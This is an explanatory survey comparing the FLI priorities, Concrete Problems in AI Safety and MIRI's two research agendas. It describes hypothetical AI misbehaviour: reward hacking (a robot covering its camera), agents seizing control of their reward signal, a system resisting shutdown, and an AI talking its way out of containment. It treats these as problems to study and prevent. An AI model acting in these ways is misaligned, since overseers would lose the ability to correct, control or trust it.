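# The AI safety research priorities of 2015 and 2016 compared with MIRI's problem lists

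## The four documents and the ideas needed to compare them

The technical field of AI safety studies how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what people want without causing serious harm in the process. Between December 2014 and July 2016, four documents set out which problems the field should work on. Established AI researchers wrote or endorsed two of them. One is the list of research priorities that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, attached to an open letter in January 2015. The other is a paper that researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published in June 2016. The remaining two documents came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studied how to make smarter-than-human AI safe.

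Mallah (2017), who mapped the field for FLI, acknowledged borrowing heavily from each of the four documents. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a paper on teaching agents what their users want through feedback, also cites all four among the works it builds on.

### The documents in order of date

The earliest of the four documents is MIRI's first list, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests: A Technical Research Agenda", by its researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. MIRI released it on 23 December 2014, and the accompanying blog post, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, referred readers to six supporting technical papers. In July 2016 MIRI renamed it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), or the agent foundations agenda for short. Some later papers date it to 2017, when it was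 due to appear in an anthology under the new title. Soares and Fallenstein start from three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. They wanted to identify theoretical work that researchers could begin at once and that would make those challenges easier to meet later. They ended with what they called a "call to arms".

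The open letter followed less than three weeks later. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, reprinted the text in its notice *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) on 11 January 2015, when over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed. The letter's own web page, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is dated 28 October 2015, but the letter was already circulating in January. The short letter recommends more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and leaves the details to an attachment with nearly the same title.

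That attachment, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), is the FLI priorities document. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, drafted it with Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the physicist Max Tegmark. The version of 23 January 2015 also credits Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah with major input. It addresses economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists, and its authors warn repeatedly that their examples are not exhaustive. In December 2015 *AI Magazine* published a lightly revised version by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) under the same title. By then the letter had nearly 7,000 signatures, and the three felt obliged to reject the charge that their agenda was "anti-AI". A longer companion, the Future of Life Institute's *A survey of research questions for robust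 and beneficial AI* (2016), collects example projects for each area.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 21 June 2016) is a paper for machine-learning researchers. Its authors were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. The paper reviews existing work on five problems that they judged "ready for experimentation today" and proposes experiments on each. It covers accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a machine-learning system. The authors supported research on privacy, fairness, security and economic effects, but set these topics aside as separate problems.

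MIRI announced its second agenda five weeks later, on 27 July 2016. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveys eight research areas to find which design principles can best keep learning systems aligned with their operators' interests as those systems become more intelligent and autonomous. The other two authors were Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, and all four worked at MIRI. In its announcement, *New paper* (2016), MIRI committed about half of its time to this machine-learning agenda and the rest to the old one. Jessica Taylor led the new team. In a talk that MIRI later posted as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, she said its aim was to learn how to train a smarter-than-human system to carry out large, useful tasks, such as curing cancer or building a million houses.

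### The cleaning robot and the basic terms

Amodei and colleagues illustrate their problems with a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office. The robot is an *agent*, a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Its *environment* is everything it can perceive or affect, including the messes, a vase on the floor, the electrical sockets and the people at their desks. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. One very simple policy, which the paper uses as a baseline for measuring impact, is to stand still.

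In this literature, words such as "goals" and "beliefs" do not imply that a system has an inner life. Taylor and colleagues say that a system "has goals" if it is optimising some objective function, and that it "has beliefs" about a domain if it can make predictions or answer questions about it.

The *objective function* is the formal quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise. Suppose they give the robot one point for every mess it clears in an hour. It can clear 20 messes if it goes round the vase and 21 if it knocks the vase over. A robot that maximises this score will knock the vase over, because the function doesn't count the damage, even though the designers would have objected to it.

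Such a robot would probably learn its policy by *reinforcement learning*. The designers specify a reward, a number the robot receives after each step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward over a session, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. That total is the objective function. In *supervised learning*, people instead supply examples labelled with the right answers. To teach the robot what it may throw away, they might label photographs of sweet wrappers as rubbish and photographs of mobile phones as property, and an algorithm would fit a model that predicts the labels of new objects. Amodei and colleagues discuss only these two settings, though they expect similar problems in others. Some of their problems only make sense in reinforcement learning, where the system's actions change the inputs it receives next.

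The agent foundations agenda relies more on the *utility function*, a term from decision theory. A utility function U assigns a number to each way the world might turn out. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action a with the largest sum of P(w | a) × U(w) over all possible outcomes w, where P(w | a) is the probability of outcome w if the agent takes action a. Much of the agenda concerns what the terms of that formula should mean for an agent that is itself part of the world. Utility and reward can differ. If the robot's reward depends on how many messes its camera shows, it can earn full reward in a filthy office by covering the camera, but a utility function defined over the actual state of the floor would assign that outcome a low value.

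Soares and Fallenstein use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of *superintelligence*, a system "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". They call a smarter-than-human system *aligned* if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. The cleaning robot is far from superintelligent. Amodei and colleagues thought that researchers could discuss accidents productively without such extreme cases, whereas both MIRI agendas are aimed at solutions that would still work for systems far more capable than any that existed at the time.

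The robot can go wrong in five ways, one for each of the concrete problems:

- It knocks over the vase because doing so lets it clean faster. This is a negative side effect, a harmful change that the objective function neither asks for nor penalises.
- It switches off its vision, covers messes with something it cannot see through, or hides from the people who would report new ones. This is reward hacking: the score goes up and the designer's intent is defeated.
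- It throws away something that belonged to someone, because its designers could not ask the staff about every object. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting safe behaviour when the true objective is too costly to check often.
- It tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Safe exploration means learning by trial without trials of that sort.
- It learns to clean in an office and then applies the same strategies on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. Distributional shift is the difference between the inputs in training and those in use.

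### The headings of the four lists

Taylor and colleagues number their eight problems without grouping them. The two groups in the last rows come from MIRI's announcement.

| Document | Group | Headings |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations agenda (2014) | Highly reliable agent designs | Realistic world-models (learning about a world that contains the agent); decision theory (identifying the best available action); logical uncertainty (uncertainty about consequences not yet computed); Vingean reflection (reasoning about a more capable successor) |
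| | Error-tolerant agent designs | Corrigibility (not resisting correction or shutdown); utility indifference (having no incentive to cause or prevent a switch of preferences); domesticity (having a low impact) |
| | Value specification | Multi-level world-models; ambiguity identification; operator modeling (inferring what the operators prefer); normative uncertainty (uncertainty about moral claims) |
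| FLI priorities document (2015) | Short term: economic impact | Labor market forecasting; other market disruptions; policy for managing adverse effects; economic measures |
| | Short term: law and ethics | Liability and law for autonomous vehicles; machine ethics; autonomous weapons; privacy; professional ethics; policy questions |
| | Short term: computer science for robust AI | Verification; validity; security; control |
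| | Long term | Verification; validity; security; control |
| Concrete Problems (2016) | Wrong objective function | Avoiding negative side effects; avoiding reward hacking |
| | Objective function too expensive to evaluate often | Scalable oversight |
| | Undesirable behaviour during learning | Safe exploration; robustness to distributional shift |
| MIRI's machine-learning agenda (2016) | Safety by reducing autonomy | Inductive ambiguity identification (noticing when the training data leave an answer open); robust human imitation; informed oversight (helping an overseer judge the system's performance) |
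| | Safety without reducing autonomy | Generalizable environmental goals (goals about the world instead of sensory data); conservative concepts (excluding odd edge cases); impact measures; mild optimization (stopping when the goal is well enough achieved); averting instrumental incentives (removing default reasons to deceive operators or compete for resources) |

### What "mainstream" can mean

Whether the FLI priorities document and Concrete Problems are the mainstream lists, in contrast to MIRI's two, depends on what "mainstream" means. It could refer to endorsement by the leaders of the field, to the authors' employers, or to method, and these give different answers.

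If "mainstream" means endorsed by prominent AI researchers, the FLI priorities document fits best. The signatories of the letter include Tom Dietterich, president of the main professional association for AI researchers, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and the three founders of DeepMind. Concrete Problems had no comparable list of signatories, but its authors worked at leading laboratories and universities. If "mainstream" instead means experimental work on current machine-learning systems, Concrete Problems fits best. The FLI priorities document fits this second meaning only partly, since its long-term half includes questions about the foundations of reasoning. MIRI's machine-learning agenda comes somewhat closer to the mainstream in this sense because it builds on published work in areas such as active learning and Bayesian neural networks.

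Amodei and colleagues placed MIRI in a "futurist community" alongside the Future of Humanity Institute, and described its work as more philosophical than theirs and little concerned with modern machine learning. That description seems fair for what MIRI had published up to June 2016, though MIRI's machine-learning agenda made it out of date within weeks. Amodei and colleagues listed the open letter and the FLI priorities document separately, among other calls for work on safety.

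The people behind these documents were more closely connected than the categories suggest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, were among the first to sign the open letter. Soares, Fallenstein, and Christiano and Steinhardt from the later Concrete Problems team also signed. A signature alone is thin evidence of a shared view, because signers endorsed little beyond a call for more research, and the letter presents the attached priorities as examples. Muehlhauser was a little more involved, since the FLI priorities document thanks him for valuable feedback. Concrete Problems, which came out a month before Taylor's own agenda, thanks her for helpful discussions.

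Christiano is the strongest link. A Future of Life Institute (FLI) grant supported his work on Concrete Problems. In 2014 he wrote a technical report for MIRI on probability and logic, and co-authored a paper on cooperation between programs with Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky, each of whom co-authored one of MIRI's two agendas. Taylor and colleagues write that conversations with him inspired some of their eight topics. FLI also funded work on the kind of problem that MIRI had put forward. Its *2015 grant program* includes a project to seek formal foundations for alignment and to improve toy models of a corrigible agent.

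## The 2015 priorities document and what it took from MIRI

The open letter of January 2015 is four paragraphs long. Its signatories agreed that AI research was making steady progress, that its impact on society would probably grow, and that the field had so far focused on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". They thought AI might even help eradicate disease and poverty. The letter's only reference to danger is the phrase "potential pitfalls".

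Journalists read more into the letter than it said. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* introduced it as a response to concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", which the letter does not mention. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) listed 13 outlets that had covered the story, including the BBC and CNBC. The CIO article reported more than 1,000 signatories, and FLI's page now shows 11,251. The names at the top of the list probably had more effect than the total. According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, agreement among leading researchers moved Elon Musk to commit $10 million to research on the subject.

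CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, described the attached priorities as the result of a private conference that FLI and CSER had organised that month. Some of the drafting probably predates the conference, since one reference has an access date of 27 November 2014.

### Four kinds of robustness

For Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, a robust system is one whose benefits are guaranteed. In *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* they sort the ways a system can fall short into four areas of research, three of which come with a question that an engineer might ask:

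- Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. "Did I build the system right?"
- Validity means ensuring that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviours or consequences. "Did I build the right system?"
- Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by unauthorised parties.
- Control means keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running. "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

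Verification had the best record of the four areas. Engineers had already checked a complete operating-system kernel, seL4, against a mathematical specification, which gave a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Russell and his co-authors hoped researchers could do the same for the design of an AI system by building it from separate modules, such as a predictive model and a utility function, and combining the guarantees for each module into one for the whole system.

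AI systems are harder to verify than ordinary software. A proof about ordinary software assumes a fixed, fully known machine, but a robot works in surroundings that its designer only partly knows. Designers therefore let the system learn, and guarantees about learning are weak. The usual guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model's error is at most ε. Such bounds mostly hold in simplified settings, such as those where every example comes independently from the same source, and even there they require impractically large amounts of data.

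A successful proof would still leave the question of validity open. A verification theorem for an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", and a system that satisfies it can go wrong in two ways.

In the first case, the assumption φ is false. Suppose an engineer proves that a cleaning robot never hits anyone as long as people in the building move at less than two metres per second. If somebody runs down the corridor, the proof no longer applies.

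A system can satisfy its formal requirement and still do things people dislike, because the requirement was wrong. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" takes an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner is required to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its container onto the floor. If the floor has 10 grams of dirt, cleaning it once scores 10 grams, but dumping the dirt and cleaning it up another nine times scores 100. The robot will repeat this for as long as it can, complying with the requirement at every step. The designer should have required a clean floor instead.

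The two failures can also combine, when meeting requirement ψ is harmful only if assumption φ is false. In the terms of Concrete Problems, a false φ is close to distributional shift, and a wrong ψ is a wrong objective function. According to the 2015 document, there is no way to prove a specification correct, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check it against. The document notes that software engineers often find it harder to write a correct specification than correct code.

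The 2015 priorities document's short-term work on control concerns vehicles and weapons in particular. The document calls for research on how a car should hand control to its driver and, more generally, on which decisions in a team of people and computers most need human judgement.

### The long-term half beside MIRI's list

MIRI's influence shows in the second half, where Russell, Dewey and Tegmark apply the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Eight of the 95 entries in the reference list belong to MIRI's programme: the agent foundations agenda, five other technical reports from 2014 whose titles largely repeat the agenda's headings, a workshop paper on corrigibility, and the paper on cooperation between programs that Christiano co-wrote. All eight appear only in the long-term half, where they make up about a fifth of the works cited.

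| Long-term passage | Heading it falls under | Nearest heading in MIRI's 2014 agenda | MIRI works cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying systems that modify or improve themselves | Verification | Vingean reflection | 1 |
| How learned human concepts carry over to radically new contexts | Validity | Multi-level world-models; ambiguity identification | 0 |
| Reasoning with limited computing resources | Validity | No separate heading | 0 |
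| Decisions that correlate with those of other agents | Validity | Decision theory | 2 |
| Agents embedded in their environments | Validity | Realistic world-models | 1 |
| Uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs | Validity | Logical uncertainty | 1 |
| Aligning a system's values with ours | Validity | Value specification (the whole group) | 2 |
| Containers for systems that might misbehave | Security | None | 0 |
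| Systems that do not resist shutdown or a change of purpose | Control | Corrigibility; utility indifference | 1 |
| Limiting the acquisition of resources | Control | Domesticity | 0 |

The passage on self-modification follows MIRI closely. A system might rewrite itself many times, and its designers would like each version to prove that the next is safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out the obvious method, because a sufficiently strong formal system cannot establish the reliability of another system like itself without becoming inconsistent. The document cites MIRI's report on Vingean reflection and a paper by the mathematician Nik Weaver, and leaves open whether anyone can overcome this difficulty. It also calls for a general theory connecting what a system is for with what its physical parts do, a topic with no heading in MIRI's agenda. Such a theory would let engineers apply formal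 tools to systems built without verification in mind.

One sentence of the validity section covers decision theory, realistic world-models and logical uncertainty. Its examples of open problems are how an agent should allow for correlations between its own behaviour and that of others, how it should reason about a world that contains it, and how it should treat facts that follow from its beliefs but that it hasn't worked out. The document adds that these problems "appear deeply linked" and might be better studied together.

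The passage on values starts from the problem in MIRI's report on value learning, that nobody can write down human preferences in full. Its example is a utility function that covers an entire body of law. Even a literal rendering of the law was far beyond existing methods, and it would have worked badly because legislators expect people to interpret the law case by case. Reinforcement learning doesn't avoid the problem. According to the document, a very capable agent would probably try to manipulate its reward signal or seize direct control of it, an effect comparable to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

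In its section on control, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" uses MIRI's word "corrigible" for systems that do not avoid being shut down or repurposed, and says that both theoretical and practical work on them looks tractable. The argument that makes corrigibility necessary is that staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any task, and for this the paper cites Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, and Nick Bostrom rather than MIRI. Counting the MIRI papers it cites therefore understates how much the two lists have in common, since some of the shared ideas came from writers outside MIRI.

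### What changed in the borrowing

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark took the foundational problems that MIRI had presented as one programme and divided them among verification, validity and control. They cited earlier academic work alongside them, including a 2004 paper by the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz for the correlation problem, and papers by Eric Horvitz from 1987 and Russell himself from 1995 for the problem of limited computing resources. A reader could take the whole group for a continuation of ordinary computer science. The document offered less support for logical uncertainty. The January version cites MIRI's report and a website on numerical methods, and the version in *AI Magazine* cites only MIRI's report.

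Russell and his co-authors also changed the purpose of the problems. MIRI had put superintelligence in the title of its agenda, but they write of "very general and capable" systems and discuss superintelligence only at the end of the section on control. There they rely on long quotations from two other projects. One of these, a 2008–09 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". Russell and his co-authors mention MIRI by name only in that part of the section, where they suggest that researchers could "extend or critique" its approach but do not adopt it themselves.

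On values, the priorities document gives more space than MIRI's headings do to *inverse reinforcement learning*, an existing method in which a system watches someone act and infers what that person is trying to achieve. Russell had proposed it in 1998 and developed it with Andrew Ng in 2000. MIRI's agenda includes operator modelling, which is similar, and normative uncertainty, the question of how to act when unsure which moral claims are true. The priorities document comes closest to normative uncertainty in a remark that more difficult, indirect ways of specifying goals might become workable as systems improve.

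The documents differ most clearly in the reason they give for studying the foundations. In the article *AI Magazine* printed in December, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write that solutions may make very capable systems "much more reliable and predictable". The corresponding paragraph of the FLI survey is nearly identical, but in place of this sentence it has a warning that anyone who designs a powerful system without a thorough understanding of these issues risks "the collapse of shaky foundations". The article thus presents theory as an improvement that a careful engineer would like to have, while the survey suggests that a project may fail without it. Both claims are hedged, and neither comes with an example of a system that failed for lack of decision theory or an account of logical uncertainty.

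### The longer survey

The survey is closer to MIRI in other ways too. It thanks "Nate Soares and MIRI for their technical agenda", an Oxford workshop that had analysed and expanded the agenda, and Muehlhauser for a list of possible strategic projects. It was written for people who might apply for funding, and it breaks broad areas into questions that a single project could take on.

The compilers added passages under validity on ethics and on goal stability, the question of whether a system that improves itself will keep the goals its designers gave it. A person offered an intelligence-boosting brain implant would refuse it if it would make them want to kill the people they love, and one might expect a machine to protect its goals in the same way. The compilers ask whether this is true in general and suggest looking for evidence in people, for example in whether values survive the growth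 of intelligence from childhood through adolescence. They also ask which decision theory an agent would still endorse after reflecting on it, since the standard causal theory fails that test in general.

Another addition is the *ontological crisis*, which occurs when an agent's goals refer to something that its improved model of the world no longer contains. In the survey's example, programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. The AI starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but later reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds no souls in it. Its goal is now undefined, and it has no instructions for what to do instead. The compilers feared the same problem with goals that sound safer, such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

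The survey goes beyond MIRI's agenda in two places. First, it proposes less ambitious work in case formal verification proves too expensive for the teams closest to building superintelligence, such as finding out which kinds of bug are most dangerous, or persuading the makers of programming languages to have programs raise an error when a number grows too large to store. Second, it expands the short passage on containers into a research programme with separate projects on software, hardware and the people in charge. One project would replicate the "AI box experiment", in which a person playing an AI tries to talk a human guard into letting it out. Another would design automatic alarms, and a further passage covers detecting an intent to deceive. The survey ends with chapters on forecasting and on policy and collaboration.

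### What MIRI's lists lacked, and what FLI left open

The FLI priorities document begins with economics and law. Neither of MIRI's agendas has a heading for those subjects, or for weapons, privacy or computer security.

The economic questions include which jobs machines will take over and in what order, whether GDP per head still measures welfare in a heavily automated economy, and which policies could support people without work. Another question is what determines whether groups that don't need to work flourish. The document's examples of such groups range from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of present-day Qatar.

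On liability, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" notes that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual US traffic deaths, the manufacturers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. On autonomous weapons, it asks whether anyone can define autonomy precisely enough for a ban, and who would be responsible for what a permitted weapon did. The December version also asks whether oppressors and terrorists would come to favour such weapons. The paper also asks how the right to privacy should limit what AI systems may work out from cameras, phone lines and emails.

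The computer security section deals with adversaries, which the other sections leave out. According to the document, attackers would target AI systems as these took on critical roles, and would probably use machine learning themselves. The document calls for hardware and software designed to rule out whole classes of flaw, including the type behind the Heartbleed bug of 2014. It also calls for learning methods that detect intrusions, and ways for networked systems to judge which other systems to trust.

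Russell, Dewey and Tegmark did not rank this wide range of topics by importance. They divided the topics by time horizon and called them examples. A reader deciding what to fund or study could not learn from the document whether the theory of embedded agents should come before the law of driverless cars. The lack of a ranking probably made the letter easier to sign, since an economist could support it without a view on Gödel's theorem. It also means that the inclusion of MIRI's problems shows only that the three authors considered them worth some research.

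"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" bases its case for long-term research on the chance that researchers will build systems with human-like breadth. It argues that few people could be confident that this chance is negligible, given how such predictions have fared. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. If the chance is not negligible, a modest investment in safety research would be justified in the same way as home insurance, which people buy although their houses are unlikely to burn down. The paper does not claim that advanced AI will probably go wrong.

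The comparison with insurance leaves out a step. A fire is itself a loss, while success in building such a system only makes a loss possible. The argument therefore also depends on how likely the system was to do serious harm, and how much research done in 2015 could reduce that likelihood. The document gives no estimate of either. The argument may still be sound, because the stakes are large and the sums under consideration were small, but it could not persuade someone who accepts that such systems are coming and expects engineers to fix the problems along the way.

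### The grants of 2015 and the map of 2017

FLI used Musk's donation to fund projects based on the list. On 1 July 2015 it announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Musk's money covered $6 million, and the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), it contributed because the good proposals would have cost more than the money available.

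MIRI received $299,310, or about 4 per cent of the total. According to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015), $250,000 was for three years of workshops and research on its technical agenda, and the other $49,310 was for AI Impacts, a project that uses data to study the implications of advanced AI. MIRI was also to collaborate on two grants to other researchers, including $227,212 for Owain Evans in Oxford to develop algorithms that learn human preferences. A news report, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, lists two other awards: $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, and $136,000 for a study of human control over AI weapons. MIRI's research grant was larger than the average award of about $190,000, but its agenda was a small part of what FLI funded.

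The rest of the money went to a broad range of topics on the list. Kumar mentions three projects on learning what people want by observing them, one on systems that explain their decisions, and a study of AI's economic effects. Tom Dietterich won a grant for methods to help a learning system notice when it was failing to cope with a new situation. Open Philanthropy thought, with low confidence, that robustness to changes of context, transparency, the calibration of uncertainty, and forecasting were especially promising. It thought the selection panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety field.

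Open Philanthropy did notice that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners, perhaps because FLI had told finalists that bids under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds. Dario Amodei, who later co-wrote Concrete Problems, helped Open Philanthropy review the first-round applications.

Mallah combined all four documents in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which he prepared for a conference that year. He kept verification, validity (now "validation"), security and control, left out the chapters on economics and law, and added an opening chapter called "Foundations". The survey therefore began with logical uncertainty, decision theory and Vingean reflection, which in 2015 had been listed among the other long-term topics. Mallah repeated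 the phrase "more reliable and predictable", but he went further than Russell, Dewey and Tegmark by calling more theoretical progress "quite necessary" for knowing with confidence what will be safe, a claim for which he cited MIRI's agenda. He still recommended a portfolio of approaches, because research teams were working from very different assumptions.

Mallah also had to decide how to group headings from the different lists. He filed three of the five concrete problems under MIRI's terms: negative side effects under impact measures, safe exploration under domesticity, and distributional shift under inductive ambiguity identification. He used the other two as headings for MIRI's problems, placing environmental goals under reward hacking and informed oversight under scalable oversight.

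## Side effects and safe exploration

Amodei and colleagues trace side effects and harmful exploration to different mistakes. A robot whose objective function leaves out vases will keep breaking them even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Harmful exploration can happen even when the objective function is correct, if an agent tries something whose consequences it doesn't yet understand.

### Penalties for changing things

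A designer can penalize a robot for breaking a particular vase, but the robot might also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. Amodei and colleagues thought it was worth looking for a general remedy because side effects are similar across tasks. They also expected side effects to be bad on average, since people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them.

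The most direct remedy is to penalize the agent for changes to the world. At each step it receives r − β·d, where r is the reward for the task, d measures how much the world differs from a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The simplest baseline is the initial state. Another is the state that would have resulted from a passive policy, such as standing still.

The choice matters whenever someone else is in the room. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box and loses 1 for taking a detour around a vase, and its designers subtract 2 for every object that ends up changed, including the box. A colleague is about to take a mug away, and the robot would lose 1 point for stopping him.

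| Plan | Reward less effort | Changed since the start | Score | Changed compared with standing still | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase, ignore the colleague | 10 | Box, vase, mug | 4 | Box, vase | 6 |
| Through the vase, stop the colleague | 9 | Box, vase | 5 | Box, vase, mug | 3 |
| Detour, ignore the colleague | 9 | Box, mug | 5 | Box | 7 |
| Detour, stop the colleague | 8 | Box | 6 | Box, mug | 4 |

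Without a penalty, the robot goes through the vase. With a penalty measured against either baseline, it takes the detour. But the initial-state baseline also gives the robot a reason to block the colleague, since blocking him scores 6 points and leaving him alone scores 5. This is because the penalty counts the missing mug against the robot, even though the mug would have moved if the robot had done nothing. The passive baseline already includes the mug's removal, so blocking him scores 4 and leaving him alone scores 7.

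No penalty size makes the initial-state baseline work in this example. The robot leaves the vase intact only if the penalty is above 1 point per object, and above 1 point it also gains by stopping the colleague. Under the passive baseline it never gains by stopping him, so the designers can choose any penalty between 1 and 9 points. At 9 points, the robot does just as well by staying where it is.

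Passivity is harder to define than the example suggests. A robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may drop it on someone. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested replacing the passive policy with a policy known to be safe but inefficient, and improving on that. The measure of distance is also hard to define, since an environment with a spinning fan could count as constant or as constantly changing.

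Designers could train the system on many tasks so that it learns the penalty instead of having it defined by hand, with one set of parameters for the task and another for side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but both should avoid knocking over furniture, so a penalty learned on one job might carry over to the other. The learned penalty would presumably be less reliable in situations unlike those in training.

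Another proposal is to penalise influence, so that the robot doesn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. One measure of influence is *empowerment*, the largest possible mutual information between the actions an agent might take and the state that follows. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, that an observer of one thing learns about another. If an agent can put the pens on a desk into eight different arrangements, an observer can tell from the desk which of eight actions the agent took, so its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

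If the agent instead has a single button that cuts off the electricity to a million houses, it can only press the button or leave it alone. Its empowerment is then at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, a third of what it had with the pens, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings, regardless of how much depends on the outcome. Amodei and colleagues give this counterexample and its converse, in which an agent has maximum empowerment because somebody writes down its every action, even if the actions have no other effect. They add that an agent penalised for empowerment might smash a vase to remove its option of smashing it later.

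The last two suggestions in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" go beyond measuring change. A system could be uncertain about its reward function and assume that random changes are probably bad. Or it could work out what the people around it want and avoid harming their interests, since a side effect that everyone likes needs no penalty. But in 2016 no practical system had a good enough model of people for the second approach to work in general.

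### Impact measures and domestic goals

MIRI's machine-learning agenda covers the same problem under "impact measures". Taylor and colleagues considered the remedies in Concrete Problems and found significant drawbacks in all of them, though they acknowledged that Amodei's team had described these drawbacks too. Their example is a system that builds a house for a homeless family. The system shouldn't tear down the neighbours' houses for materials, but it should improve the family's prospects for years to come, which is also a large effect. A penalty on total impact doesn't distinguish between these effects, and the system might reduce its penalty by building the house and then keeping the family out.

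Taylor and colleagues suggested using cause and effect to separate intended effects from unintended ones. Consequences of the finished house, such as somebody living in it, are probably intended, while damage done in the course of building it probably isn't. They concede that the rule has exceptions. A badly designed house may later collapse, which is an unintended consequence of finishing it, and buying bricks is harmless even though it isn't a consequence of the finished house. The system would still have to ask its operators about such cases.

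The FLI priorities document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, has only a phrase on the subject. In discussing why capable systems might gather resources, it proposes research on "domestic" goals, meaning goals of limited scope, and on whether a system that heavily discounts the future would acquire less. Russell and his co-authors wanted to limit what a system would try to control, whereas Amodei and colleagues mainly wanted to limit the damage it caused.

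MIRI's agenda covers both. In the talk about the agenda, posted by MIRI in 2017, Taylor illustrated "negative side-effects" with a sandwich-making system that raises its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.9999 per cent by making it harder for people to switch it off. The example involves no physical damage such as a broken vase. Taylor's suggested responses included impact penalties and mild optimisation, which means settling for a good enough plan.

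### Armstrong's 2012 post and the loopholes in it

Much of this goes back to Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, who published the blog post *The mathematics of reduced impact* in 2012. Amodei and colleagues credit it with an early, informal discussion of the problem. Armstrong thanked Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote Concrete Problems. Taylor and colleagues drew on a more developed version in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein 2017), a paper that dates from 2015. The FLI document has a looser link to Armstrong's work. It cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for "domestic" goals, but Armstrong had written in a 2013 post, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, that "domesticity" was Bostrom's name for what Armstrong called reduced impact.

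Armstrong wanted a penalty that would hold for a superintelligent system. He imagined a master AI that can only write the code of a second AI, the disciple. The code travels down a wire, and a random event will occasionally erase it. The master has to choose code that leaves the world looking much the same whether or not the code arrives. The master's goal is also limited, since it gains nothing from paper clips beyond the first thousand.

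Armstrong proposed comparing the two worlds using a long list of measurements, including each country's GDP and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. He admitted that a disciple could in theory take over the cosmos and leave them all roughly unchanged. He had more hope for a measure based on the relative importance of different facts. If nobody builds a powerful AI, the name of the next US president is more important than some obscure way to manipulate the human mind, but if an AI is trying to seize power, the order is probably reversed. An AI with reduced impact should not change that order.

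Armstrong and Levinstein's version resembles the passive-policy baseline. As Taylor and colleagues describe it, designers summarise the world in a few key features and predict those features under the AI's policy and under a null policy. The penalty is the distance between the two predictions, for instance the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into the other.

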